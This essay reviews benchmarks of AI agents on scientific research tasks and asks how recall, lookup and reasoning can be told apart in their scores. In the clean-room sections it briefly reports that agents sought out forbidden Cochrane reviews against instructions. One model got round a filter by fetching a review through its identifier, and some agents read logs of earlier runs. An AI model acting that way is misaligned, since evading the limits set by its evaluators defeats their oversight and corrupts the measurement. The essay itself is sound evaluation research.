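The same model did poorly at choosing the next experiment. On LabBench, the unrelated test built from laboratory records, Reilly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4% of the grading criteria, the lowest score of five agents. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. This is weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different abilities, because LabBench compared Gemini with newer agents and each agent attempted only 20 tasks, once each. Someone would need to run the same agents on both benchmarks to find out.

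### GPT-5's lower scores on research scenarios

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They argue that success on isolated questions doesn't make a model a researcher, just as straight As in coursework don't make a student one. Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics divided research projects into 43 recurring scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected 1,125 questions. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond. On the new questions, at its high reasoning setting, it scored 0.75 in materials science, 0.69 in biology and 0.60 in both chemistry and physics. Its average over all the scenarios was 0.658, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*.

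Song and colleagues conclude that discovery uses abilities that general science questions don't adequately test, such as refining a hypothesis and interpreting imperfect evidence. They may be right, but the gap could have several other causes.

One is the answer format. GPQA offers four options, so someone who knows nothing can expect 0.25. The usual correction for guessing is

(*s* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*),

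where *s* is the score and *n* the number of options. It turns GPT-5's 0.86 into 0.81. Some of the scenario questions are multiple choice too, but others require the model to write out a complete molecule or a number within a set tolerance. Format may therefore explain a few points of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to research. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients) and 0.23 on inferring a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. Both are chemistry scenarios from real projects, but the gap between their scores is more than twice the gap between GPQA and the lowest-scoring fields. Many retrosynthesis questions offer one sensible way to split the molecule among implausible ones, whereas the spectra questions require working out the whole structure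 from scratch.

Song and colleagues also include scenarios that they describe as practically impossible for human experts without tools, such as inferring the charge and spin of a metal atom from the structure around it. They compare the models mainly with one another, so their scores do not show how a chemist without tools would do. A low score on a question that no chemist could answer without tools is poor evidence that a model reasons badly about science.

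Missing tools could also affect other scenarios. One gives the model a molecule as a string of characters and asks whether it satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a guideline for judging whether a drug is likely to work when swallowed. The model has to estimate four properties, including the molecule's weight, and check each against a threshold. Standard chemistry software can calculate all four. For other scenarios, recall is the quickest way to answer. For example, a genetics question lists the genes near a stretch of DNA associated with a trait and asks which one is probably responsible. Someone who remembers what the genes do can work out most of the answer from that. Song and colleagues adapted some of their reaction questions from benchmarks such as GPQA, so the two kinds of question partly overlap.

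There is evidence that reasoning improves performance. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 share the same base model, but R1 reasons through a problem before answering, and it did better in most scenarios. On Lipinski's rule, turning on this reasoning raised accuracy from 0.65 to 1.00. The returns diminish, however, as GPT-5's results show. Moving from medium to high reasoning effort raised its score from 0.53 to 0.60 in chemistry but barely changed it in the other three fields. If too little reasoning were the only problem, more of it should have helped in every field. This suggests that something else limited the model, perhaps knowledge or tools, although it could also mean that GPT-5 used the extra effort badly.

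Results on the hardest questions give mixed evidence about whether success depends on knowledge or reasoning. Song and colleagues chose the 86 questions, two from each scenario, on which the leading models made the most mistakes. The standard models all scored below 0.12, as expected from that selection. GPT-5-pro, a version that costs twelve times as much to run, scored 0.224 and solved nine questions that every other model missed, which supports the view that longer reasoning helps. But leading models from different companies often gave the same wrong answer. Song and colleagues attribute this to similar training data. An error in the answer key would produce the same pattern, and they criticise older benchmarks for containing such errors.

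The gap between 0.86 and 0.60–0.75 is therefore a good reason not to use a GPQA score to predict performance on research questions, but it does not show that reasoning explains the difference. Testing that would require pairs of questions that need the same knowledge, tools and answer format but differ in how much the model has to infer. LABBench2 uses a similar design when it keeps the question the same and varies whether the model has to find the figure itself.

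Song and colleagues also gave models eight projects in which the models proposed a solution, received a result from a computer program and tried again. Scores on the questions only partly predicted success on the projects. Three models did poorly on questions about metal compounds, yet each found the best candidate among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. Models that scored well on retrosynthesis questions often proposed invalid molecules or reactions when planning a full route, and the older GPT-4o did best on that task.

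This is closer to research than answering questions is, because the model has to respond to results. But the results come from a program, so the model can trust them. A disappointing number always means a poor proposal rather than a dead reagent or a mislabelled tube. The model doesn't face Ellen's difficulty with her tissue slides, where a blank result could have come from either the idea or the technique.

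### The case for testing lookup and extraction

Defenders of these benchmarks can rightly reply that finding and reading evidence is part of a scientist's job, and that agents were bad at it. A model that read figures at close to chance in 2024 could not have helped interpret an experiment, however good its reasoning. Diagnosing a failure also requires looking some things up, as Ellen's case showed. Laurent and colleagues argue from their results that better reasoning alone will not be enough while agents struggle to find the right source and the relevant item in it.

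The LABBench2 paper describes the benchmark as a simplification of research that leaves out bench work, ambiguous goals and projects lasting days or weeks. It says the tests cover abilities chosen because they are fundamental yet easy to measure. The critics' complaint applies more to quoting the average score as a measure of research ability than to the individual tests.

The defence also gets weaker as agents improve. By early 2026, the best scores had reached 93.3% on clinical trials and 95.0% on supplied images of tables, which leaves little room to tell good agents apart. Supplementary files and databases were still far from solved. Google DeepMind's comparison table for Gemini 4 leaves out GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and LABBench2, and uses RiemannBench and Terminal-Bench-Science for science and mathematics instead.

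The figure questions are limited because researchers choose which figures to publish, and they rarely choose a gel with no bands or a plate on which the control cells died. OpenAI objects to figure-based tests for a similar reason. An agent could learn to read published charts perfectly and still have little practice with results that make a scientist suspect the experiment.

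## How can recall be told apart from reasoning in a benchmark score?

A benchmark score counts right answers but does not show how the agent reached them. Suppose a chart compares how many cells survive two drugs, and an agent correctly names the more toxic one. It may have compared the bars, or it may have remembered that one of the drugs is very toxic. To find out, researchers change something about the test, such as what the agent can see, and compare the scores. The results can be hard to interpret because one change usually affects several abilities at once.

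### Taking the evidence away

The easiest check is to ask the same question without the figure, dataset or search tool it is supposed to require. Imagine an agent that gets 80 of 100 four-option figure questions right with the figures and 45 without them. Guessing alone would get about 25 right, and correcting for guessing suggests that the agent recalled about 27 of the answers. Its score of 80 would then overstate how well it reads figures.

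Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, ran this comparison on SciConBench, a benchmark they built from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question, judges their quality and draws an overall conclusion. The database supplied 9,107 questions at the start of 2026 and 9,214 by October, and the main experiment used 268 of them. For each question, the agent writes a paragraph that should match the reviewers' conclusion. Language models split both texts into single statements and compare them. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's statements that the review supports, with a deduction for contradictions. Coverage, *C*, is the share of the reviewers' statements that the agent's paragraph includes. The score for each answer is

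*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*),

which is high only if both are high.

GPT-5.1 averaged 0.332 without tools and 0.344 with web search and a browser. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.037 or more, so GPT-5.1 got no measurable benefit from access to the evidence. Its score with the web is therefore poor evidence that it can find and weigh studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did improve with the tools, from 0.291 to 0.382.

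It is harder to say what GPT-5.1 was relying on. All 268 reviews came out after the original models' training data ended, so it could not have memorised them, but it could have known the underlying trials or an older edition of the same review. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four agents on similar questions, and each scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher when an older edition had reached the same conclusion than when no older edition existed. Those agents could search, so they may have found the older edition instead of remembering it. A model can also earn marks by making safe statements, such as that the evidence is uncertain, or by reasoning from general medical knowledge to a plausible conclusion.

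If a model's score holds up when the evidence is removed, the model didn't need the evidence, but the score doesn't show what it used instead. A collapse in the score is also ambiguous, because a model needs the chart both to read off one bar and to work out that a control failed. Removing the evidence can therefore expose recall, but it can't separate extraction from reasoning.

### Hiding the published answer

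An agent with a search engine can also find the review and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore added a "clean-room" condition, in which a filter removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or appeared after the review. The filter also blocks any page the agent opens if its text mentions Cochrane or includes the review's title.

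| System | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost all of its gain from the web, which suggests that most of the gain came from lookup. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best system in the main experiment, lost a third of its score. Most of the systems had instructions not to use Cochrane reviews, but Jung and colleagues saw agents seek them out anyway.

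The clean-room scores don't measure reasoning alone either. Neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly higher in the clean room, where they could still consult hundreds of millions of other web pages, than with no tools. Most of their clean-room scores may therefore come from what they remembered or could guess.

Newer models have scored higher. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room on a newer set of 185 reviews, though some of these dated from mid-2025 and may have been in its training data. The best possible score is close to 1, since the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues entered them as answers. But an answer can score low without being mostly false. GPT-5.1 without tools wrote about 47 statements per question, of which the review contradicted 4% and neither supported nor contradicted 59%. Some of that 59% may be true details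 that the reviewers had no reason to mention. The change in a system's score between conditions is therefore more informative than the score itself.

Filters can miss leaked answers or remove legitimate material. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past this filter by recalling a review's permanent identifier and using it to fetch the text from Europe PMC, a literature database. Jung and colleagues then fixed the problem. The filter can also remove a legitimate trial report because it cites a Cochrane review. In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, about 93% of what the filter removed was a real leak, and it caught about 97% of the leaks. Over-filtering could therefore explain a few of the lost marks, but probably not most of them.

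Gumus's experiment shows a more mundane way a clean room can mislead, which is that agents can run out of messages before they answer. When the review was available, the four agents averaged 0.84 to 0.90. They found it in at least 83% of runs but retrieved only about 4–6% of the studies it cited, so the task was largely lookup. In the clean room, where the review was hidden, the averages fell to 0.32–0.57. However, 43 of the 160 clean-room runs ended without an answer because the agent kept searching until it hit a limit of 40 messages, so the lower averages do not by themselves show that the agents could not reason about primary evidence. The runs that produced an answer averaged 0.56 to 0.64, depending on the agent.

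Gumus then doubled the limit for three of the agents on the 24 questions where any agent had reached it. The weakest agent, Ornith 1.5, raised its average on these questions from 0.11 to 0.40. The agents' ranking also depended on the limit. Knowing when to stop searching matters in research, but it is a different skill from weighing evidence. Some of the remaining gap comes from the marking scheme, which gives two of the 10 to 12 points for a combined estimate of the treatment's effect. Without the review, an agent would have to redo the reviewers' calculation to earn those points, and almost none did.

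### Changing the laws of nature

A more drastic way to prevent recall is to invent a world in which textbooks are wrong. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, has built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, report that each follows about five rules that do not hold on Earth. The rules are secret so that no model can learn them in training. In an invented example, a liquid in such a world might freeze when heated, but only near a magnet.

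An agent called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. Its harness gives the underlying model several roles in turn. The model first makes initial observations, then proposes rival hypotheses and experiments to test them. It picks the most useful experiment, runs it and goes back to proposing hypotheses. The cycle ends when the model decides to submit a theory, or after 24 hours. Other models count how many of the true rules appear in the theory, and people check many of the results.

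GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Earth's science was little help, so it would be hard to explain the five correct chemistry rules as recall. The models' successes are good evidence that they can learn from experiments.

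However, the scoring overstates the agents' ability. Each model gets three attempts at each world, and only the best counts. An agent that solves a world in half of its attempts would get full marks for it seven times out of eight. False rules also carry no penalty, so an agent that reports three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one that reports only the three true rules. In a real laboratory, a false explanation of a failed experiment can lead to weeks of work on the wrong repair.

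In early runs, some agents took a shortcut other than recall by finding and reading the logs of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but it turned a test of discovery into one of lookup, so they now isolate the runs. In another version of their report, *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), they worry that models may have an advantage in worlds that models helped to design.

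An agent tested in a world with invented laws can't rely on facts it has learned, but it can still rely on methods. Changing one condition at a time works in any orderly world, and a model may well have learned to do so from textbooks. That seems fair, since human scientists learn it the same way. A bigger problem is that diagnosing a failed experiment takes some factual knowledge that is no use in an invented world. A biologist whose PCR fails starts with a rough idea of how often templates and enzymes go bad, which an agent in an invented world lacks.

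The worlds also don't test troubleshooting. Rowstron and Chadha mention random noise in one of them, but no faulty instruments. In de Kleer and Williams's terms, Albert is forming a theory rather than troubleshooting a device, since it can trust its equipment. ARIA's separate alloy test is a little closer to laboratory work. The agent mixes 40 ingredients and gets noisy readings of the result, so it has to check whether an alloy looked promising only because of a lucky measurement.

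### Comparing exams with experiments

A benchmark can keep the facts the same and change what the agent has to do with them. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes two of the institute's benchmarks that do this. ScienceWorld, released in 2022, covers the science in an elementary-school exam, but the agent has to carry out experiments by typing commands in a simulated world. An exam might ask for the boiling point of water, while in ScienceWorld the agent may have to measure the boiling point of an unknown substance using a thermometer and a stove.

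In 2022, models that got an A on an elementary science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld. Both tests use the same concepts, so ignorance of elementary science can't explain the gap. By early 2025, however, leading models scored in the low 80s on ScienceWorld. The 2022 result is now mainly of historical interest, and it shows why a gap between knowing concepts and applying them shouldn't be assumed to be permanent.

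DiscoveryWorld, released in 2024, is harder. Its 120 tasks are set on a fictional planet and include finding the cause of an outbreak of illness. An agent may need hundreds of actions to complete one. In April 2026, Ai2 reported that some of the best systems completed about 20% of the tasks at the higher difficulty levels, compared with about 70% for scientists with advanced degrees. The 20% figure probably describes systems from about a year earlier, because the project's leader, Peter Jansen, refers to the best systems "a year ago" in the same article. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would do.

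An agent can fail such a task for reasons unrelated to scientific reasoning. It may mistype commands, lose track of where it left the thermometer or run out of steps. Giving it complete instructions for the experiment would be a useful control. An agent that still fails has trouble operating the simulation. Failure without the instructions indicates trouble with planning only if the agent succeeds with them. DiscoveryWorld partly deals with this problem by grading the agent's procedure and its understanding of the discovery separately from its success.

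*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) raises a different objection, that simulated text worlds are synthetic, so it uses measurements from published laboratory experiments. These are more realistic, but they bring back the risk that a model has read the paper. Benchmark builders face this trade-off repeatedly, because an agent can recall more of a test that closely resembles published science.

### Supplying the missing facts

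A test can also give the model the facts it needs instead of withholding information. If the model then answers correctly, its earlier failure came from a lack of knowledge, but if it still fails, there is another cause. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a method called KRUX, described in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, work through each question. They then extracted the general facts it had used, leaving out the details of the question and any part of the answer, and gave a weaker model these facts followed by the same question.

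The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues also trained versions of both on worked solutions in mathematics and science to make them reason at greater length. The table shows the share of GPQA questions each version answered correctly.

| Model | Question only | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason | 40.8% | 54.5% |
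| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to reason | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Adding the facts raised every version's score by 12 to 15 points. Both untrained models did better with the facts than their trained versions did without them. Facts extracted from a model's own reasoning made almost no difference, so the gain did not come merely from the extra text. Li and colleagues conclude that access to the relevant knowledge is a major bottleneck.

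The table also shows that reasoning matters. Once the models had the facts, training them to reason still added about 7 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama, which is at least as much as it added without the facts, or nearly so. Both knowledge and reasoning therefore limited these models.

The method probably overstates the role of knowledge, though, because choosing which facts matter is part of the task. Suppose a PCR has failed and someone tells the student that primers must match the ends of the target. This fact is general and doesn't give the answer, but it points the student to the primers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the key facts may narrow the search even for a model that already knew them.

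Li and colleagues tested that possibility with versions of the models trained only on mathematics, which also improved at science questions. When quizzed on the facts used to answer GPQA questions, the mathematics-trained Qwen got 73.0% right and the original got 72.3%. The original knew the facts about as well but had not recalled them when answering. On another exam, giving the original model the facts that the trained version had used raised its score from 59.0% to 63.7%. For these models, much of what looked like missing knowledge was a failure to recall facts they knew.

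The same project offers another way to pick out questions that need reasoning. SciReas combines 15,567 questions from ten existing benchmarks, and SciReas-Pro keeps the 1,260 that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at a low reasoning setting and right at a high one. The model has the same knowledge at both settings, so more thinking seems to have made the difference. Some questions will have been selected by luck, since a model's answers can vary between runs. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 wasn't used to select the questions, and the gap between its high and low settings still grew from 3 points on the full set to 12 on the selected questions.

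### LabBench and the choice of the next experiment

The company Gamow Labs examined these questions in real laboratory work with LabBench, which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent must commit to a laboratory's next step. The tasks come from drug discovery and genomics records that a model is unlikely to have seen online. A grader marks each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria (406 in total) based on what the laboratory decided. Biologists checked every task.

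Of the five agents that Reilly and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 5.5 met an average of 40.5% of the criteria, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 40.8%. The 95% intervals are wide (33–49% for Opus and 34–48% for Astra) because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35, which suggests that working longer was not enough to improve the score. There were 182 criteria that no agent met and 31 that all five met.

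The agents were better at interpreting results than at deciding what to do about them. They met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, such as what a measurement represents, but only 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. Opus met 52% and Astra 37% of 27 criteria about confounding factors and data quality, which are close to diagnosis. Opus met 9% and Astra 3% of the 70 criteria about designing an experiment. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first.

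If this pattern holds up, an agent could pass questions about what a figure shows, and even point out what is wrong with the data, yet be unable to pick the test that would reveal the cause. Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, found something similar in a simulated greenhouse where each agent had one year to find the best growing conditions. Three low-cost language models did clearly worse than a standard optimisation program. When other methods were applied to the evidence from a campaign, their recommendations were not significantly better. Feng therefore attributes the weakness to where the models started and which experiments they tried.

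The gap between 47% and 21% has other possible causes. An answer can identify a dozen things and earn a mark for each correct one, but it can rank only one experiment first. The builders also reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which lowers scores by design. The 41% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would make a good decision in a laboratory.

The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as the right one. A laboratory may run an experiment first because the cells are ready or because a colleague knows the technique, and the records may not mention this. The five agents failed all 13 criteria on the first experiment, 65 failures out of 65, though agents choosing at random among a few sensible experiments would probably have matched the laboratory now and then. So the agents may share a bad habit, or the laboratories may have had reasons the agents could not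 see. Singhal says builders of such tasks have to separate idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning, but this is hard to do from the record of a single choice.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) also uses real research records and has a partial safeguard. It builds a simulated "twin" of each laboratory, in which agents can run experiments, and replays an expert's route from the record in that twin. The expert routes average 97.8 out of 100, which shows that a good score is achievable but not that the expert's route was the best one, because the twin and the route come from the same record.

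### One sentence of help

To test whether their criteria were unreasonable, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without adding any biology or stating the answer. Astra then got all five right.

One task concerned four treatments that kill cells. One compound triggered an unusually strong early signal from NF-κB, a protein that controls many genes, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," Astra's score on the task went from 4 of 20 criteria to 15.

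In another task, a laboratory was choosing how much of an enzyme to use, and for how long, to cut DNA into fragments. All five agents preferred the condition whose most common fragment was 238 base pairs long. They overlooked a broad shoulder on the graph, which meant that a lot of the DNA was still uncut. The laboratory had chosen a condition with a peak at 210 base pairs and no shoulder. Astra agreed with the laboratory when told to judge the whole distribution of sizes. This is the published example closest to an experimental failure, because the reaction had partly failed and the agents had been given the evidence.

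| Task | Score before | Score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments on cell death | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Candidate coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| DNA motifs across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of DNA-cutting condition | 35% | 40% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for all five reversals, even though Astra had only one run with each hint. If it had a 50% chance of getting each decision right on a second try without help, it would get all five right only once in 32 times. Its real chances were probably lower, since none of the five agents had managed any of them the first time. The criteria within a task are also not independent. In the cell-death task, one better decision led to ten other marks, so the 406 criteria amount to far fewer separate tests.

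Still, whoever wrote the hints knew the right answers. Once Astra has designed two experiments, a sentence describing the purpose of one comes close to revealing which it should rank first. A hint might also lead an agent to an arbitrary choice that a laboratory made for convenience, so the result only partly answers the worry about unreasonable criteria. Running the same tasks with an equally firm but irrelevant hint would be a useful control. Gamow Labs also offers to produce tasks like these for customers, so it benefits from a finding that agents fail at something important and could learn to do it. That is a reason to want an independent replication.

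The results with hints seem to contradict KRUX. Li and colleagues improved models' performance by supplying scientific facts and concluded that access to knowledge was a bottleneck, whereas Gamow Labs improved a model's performance with hints that contained no biology and wrote of "a reasoning bottleneck". The models may explain some of the difference, since one with 7 or 8 billion parameters has more gaps in its knowledge than GPT-6 Astra and is more likely to benefit from added facts. The tasks also differ. A model must supply most of the facts itself to answer an exam question, while LabBench provides a folder of evidence.

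But the two results are similar. The original Qwen model could answer questions about many of the facts it needed, and Astra had the evidence it needed, but neither used what it had until somebody pointed to it. Reilly and colleagues describe the problem both ways, as they also write that the models have the knowledge but "do not reliably recall it". Thinking of the right fact at the right moment involves both memory and judgement, and none of these methods cleanly assigns it to one or the other. It is also an ordinary part of diagnosis. A biologist may know that enzymes lose their activity in storage, yet spend a week redesigning primers before thinking to check the enzyme.

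Comparing general hints with specific ones could show what the agents lack. The hint to start with the experiment that distinguishes a cause from a factor that merely accompanies it would suit almost any laboratory, so a harness could include it in every task. If that raised scores on new tasks, the agents would mostly have lacked a reminder of good method, which is easy to provide. The hint about the DNA fragments is useful only to someone who already suspects that the shape of the graph matters. If agents improve only with hints of that kind, they still depend on a person to notice what is wrong.

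## Do questions about failed laboratory protocols test diagnosis?

Some benchmarks include troubleshooting questions, which describe a laboratory procedure that gave a bad result and ask for the cause or the fix. OpenAI uses several sets of these questions to help decide which safeguards a model needs, because it suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill, particularly in troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to do serious biological harm. If these questions measure diagnosis, the complaint that benchmarks ignore experimental failure no longer holds.

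### One wrong step in a familiar protocol

ProtocolQA is the LAB-Bench category on faulty protocols. Question writers introduce an error into a common published protocol, describe the laboratory result, and ask how to fix the procedure. The original version is multiple choice.

A question might describe a protocol for purifying DNA on a small column of silica. The DNA sticks to the silica, a wash that is mostly ethanol removes impurities, and water then releases the DNA into a clean tube. In the altered version, the wash is plain water, and the final tube contains almost no DNA. The proposed fixes are to use an ethanol wash, spin the column for longer, start with more cells, or store the product at a lower temperature. Someone who understands the chemistry can work out that the water wash released the DNA too early, so it was discarded with the impurities. But someone who has only read many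 such protocols can also pick the ethanol wash without looking at the result, because such protocols usually include one.

This shortcut is easier when the protocol is familiar, since a model may have seen the correct version many times in training. Multiple choice also makes it easier, because a model that would never have thought of the wash may recognise the right answer in the list. Deleting the reported result from every question would show how much the models rely on the shortcut. If their scores stayed about the same, they would be comparing each protocol with a remembered version and ignoring the evidence of failure.

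OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short-answer format and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the median expert scored 42% and the experts' "consensus" scored 54%. OpenAI still called 54% the consensus when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but its later reports describe the same figure as the 80th percentile of the experts. The change matters because a consensus score pools the group's answers, whereas the 80th percentile is the score of one good member. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September 2026, well below 54% but about level with the median expert.

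Removing the answer options makes recognition less useful, but it may also leave some questions with more than one good answer, since the clearly best option on a list may be only one of several reasonable fixes. ProtocolQA2, the successor in LABBench2, should have less of this problem because Laurent and colleagues had experts write its questions without options from the start. They also favoured longer and more complex protocols.

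The experts who wrote ProtocolQA2 took protocols from protocols.io and the methods sections of journals, and added some of their own, including unpublished ones. Their instructions were to plant an error that would cause an "unambiguous negative result" and then pose a hypothetical scenario with that result. A writer can therefore produce a question without running the altered protocol, basing the answer key on a prediction of what would happen. Such a prediction is safe enough for a gross error like the water wash, but less so for a subtle one, because real protocols tolerate a good deal of imprecision. An incubation a few degrees too warm, for example, may change nothing.

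### TroubleshootingBench and its unpublished protocols

OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in August 2025 to test models on unfamiliar protocols. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote up procedures that they had used and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. For each protocol, they wrote three questions, each of which introduced a subtle or realistic error, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and described the failed outcome. After independent review, the set had 52 protocols and 156 short-answer questions.

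The changed steps make proofreading less effective. If a protocol departs from common practice in five places and only one is the planted fault, a model that looks for departures and picks one at random will be right a fifth of the time. To do better, it has to know which departures are harmless or work out which one would produce the reported result.

Having three questions per protocol also limits how well a model can score by always naming the protocol's most common problem. If the three questions have different answers, such a model can get at most one right, or 33% overall. The best models now score clearly above that, so they must be using something specific to each question. This may be the failed result or just an odd detail in the description of what the scientist did.

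Twelve other experts with PhDs took the test. OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, roughly what the third-best expert scored, as its threshold. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below that threshold. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had given extra training on expert biological data, including material on debugging protocols, to find out how dangerous the model could become.

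The table shows more recent scores on TroubleshootingBench and OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 Sol figures in July 2026. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September.

| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
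| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | not given | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no marks. Counting refusals as correct makes sense for a company that wants to know the most harm a model could do, but it overstates how much help a researcher would get. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra appears to have refused about 15% of the questions. If it had answered those as well as the rest, its score would be about 57%.

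The virology test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, gives the model a laboratory scenario and four to ten statements. The model has to select all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so it explains very little of a 56% score. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%.

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions on know-how that people acquire by doing and seldom write down. Its threshold is a consensus score, which OpenAI calculates by taking the experts' most common response to each question as their joint answer. According to OpenAI, only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Yet in August 2025, every model it tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts. So either some of this know-how is in written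 sources, or a model can infer it or eliminate the wrong options.

### Nearly saturated at 48%

GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on TroubleshootingBench than GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks the difference could be noise and that the test may be approaching saturation, the point at which better models stop getting better scores. OpenAI is considering retiring the test, although its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, still includes it.

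Noise is a good explanation for small differences in scores. With 156 questions, a score of 48% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and probably more because the questions come in groups of three. Saturation would be surprising on a test where half the marks are still available. It would mean that nobody could work out the answers to most of the remaining questions from the text, perhaps because several faults would produce the same result and the writer had only one in mind.

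The experts' low scores also suggest this. If roughly the third-best of twelve people with relevant doctorates scores 36%, either the questions are extremely hard or many sensible answers don't match the key. In the second case, the test partly measures skill at guessing which error a question writer would choose, and models might be good at that for reasons that have little to do with experiments. But if the answers can be worked out, OpenAI would be retiring a test that could still measure plenty of progress. It could find out by giving the same questions to several experts. If the experts independently agree on the intended answers to questions the models miss, the models still have something to learn.

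Astra scored about 13 points below the expert threshold on ProtocolQA, which uses common published protocols with glaring errors, and 12 points above the threshold on the test that uses unpublished protocols with subtle errors. A model that relied mainly on recall should do better on ProtocolQA, which has also been public since 2024.

This comparison has weaknesses, because different experts took the two tests and removing the answer options may have made the ProtocolQA questions worse. Astra's scores on the two tests differ by only 7 points. Most of the reversal comes from the experts, who did much worse on the unpublished protocols, possibly because they too were relying on familiarity.

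### Adapting a protocol that has not failed

*BenchBench-Protocol*, which Benchling released in August 2026, is based on changes that scientists made to protocols, not invented errors. Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with the versions that users of Benchling's software had adapted for their own experiments. They turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols, each with a rubric based on what the scientist changed and which later steps the change affected. At least two scientists with PhDs and three years of laboratory experience reviewed every task. The model receives the published protocol and a question in a scientist's own style, can search the web, and gives one written answer.

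Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested, graded the answers. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, its own score rose by 11 points and the average score by 6, which might mean it favours its own answers. But it came first under both graders, so its lead doesn't depend on grading itself.

Adapting a protocol is mostly a different task from diagnosing a failure, because the scientist knows the change and has to predict its effects, rather than working back from a known effect to its cause. For example, a scientist might replace one fluorescent dye with another that glows in a different colour. The microscope then needs a different filter, and the new colour may overlap with that of a second dye used later in the protocol.

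Adapting a protocol and diagnosing a failed one both require predicting effects from causes. To apply Bayes' rule, a diagnostician has to judge how likely the result would be given each cause. A model that cannot foresee that two colours will overlap is unlikely to suspect overlap when the image looks wrong. Success at adaptation is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model can decide between causes.

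Only 29 of the 149 tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. Another 38 are about checking a plan, 35 about interpreting a measurement or result, 23 about record-keeping and four about proposing a follow-up experiment. Sivakumar and colleagues assigned each task to the category with the most weight in its rubric, so some of the other tasks may also include a little troubleshooting.

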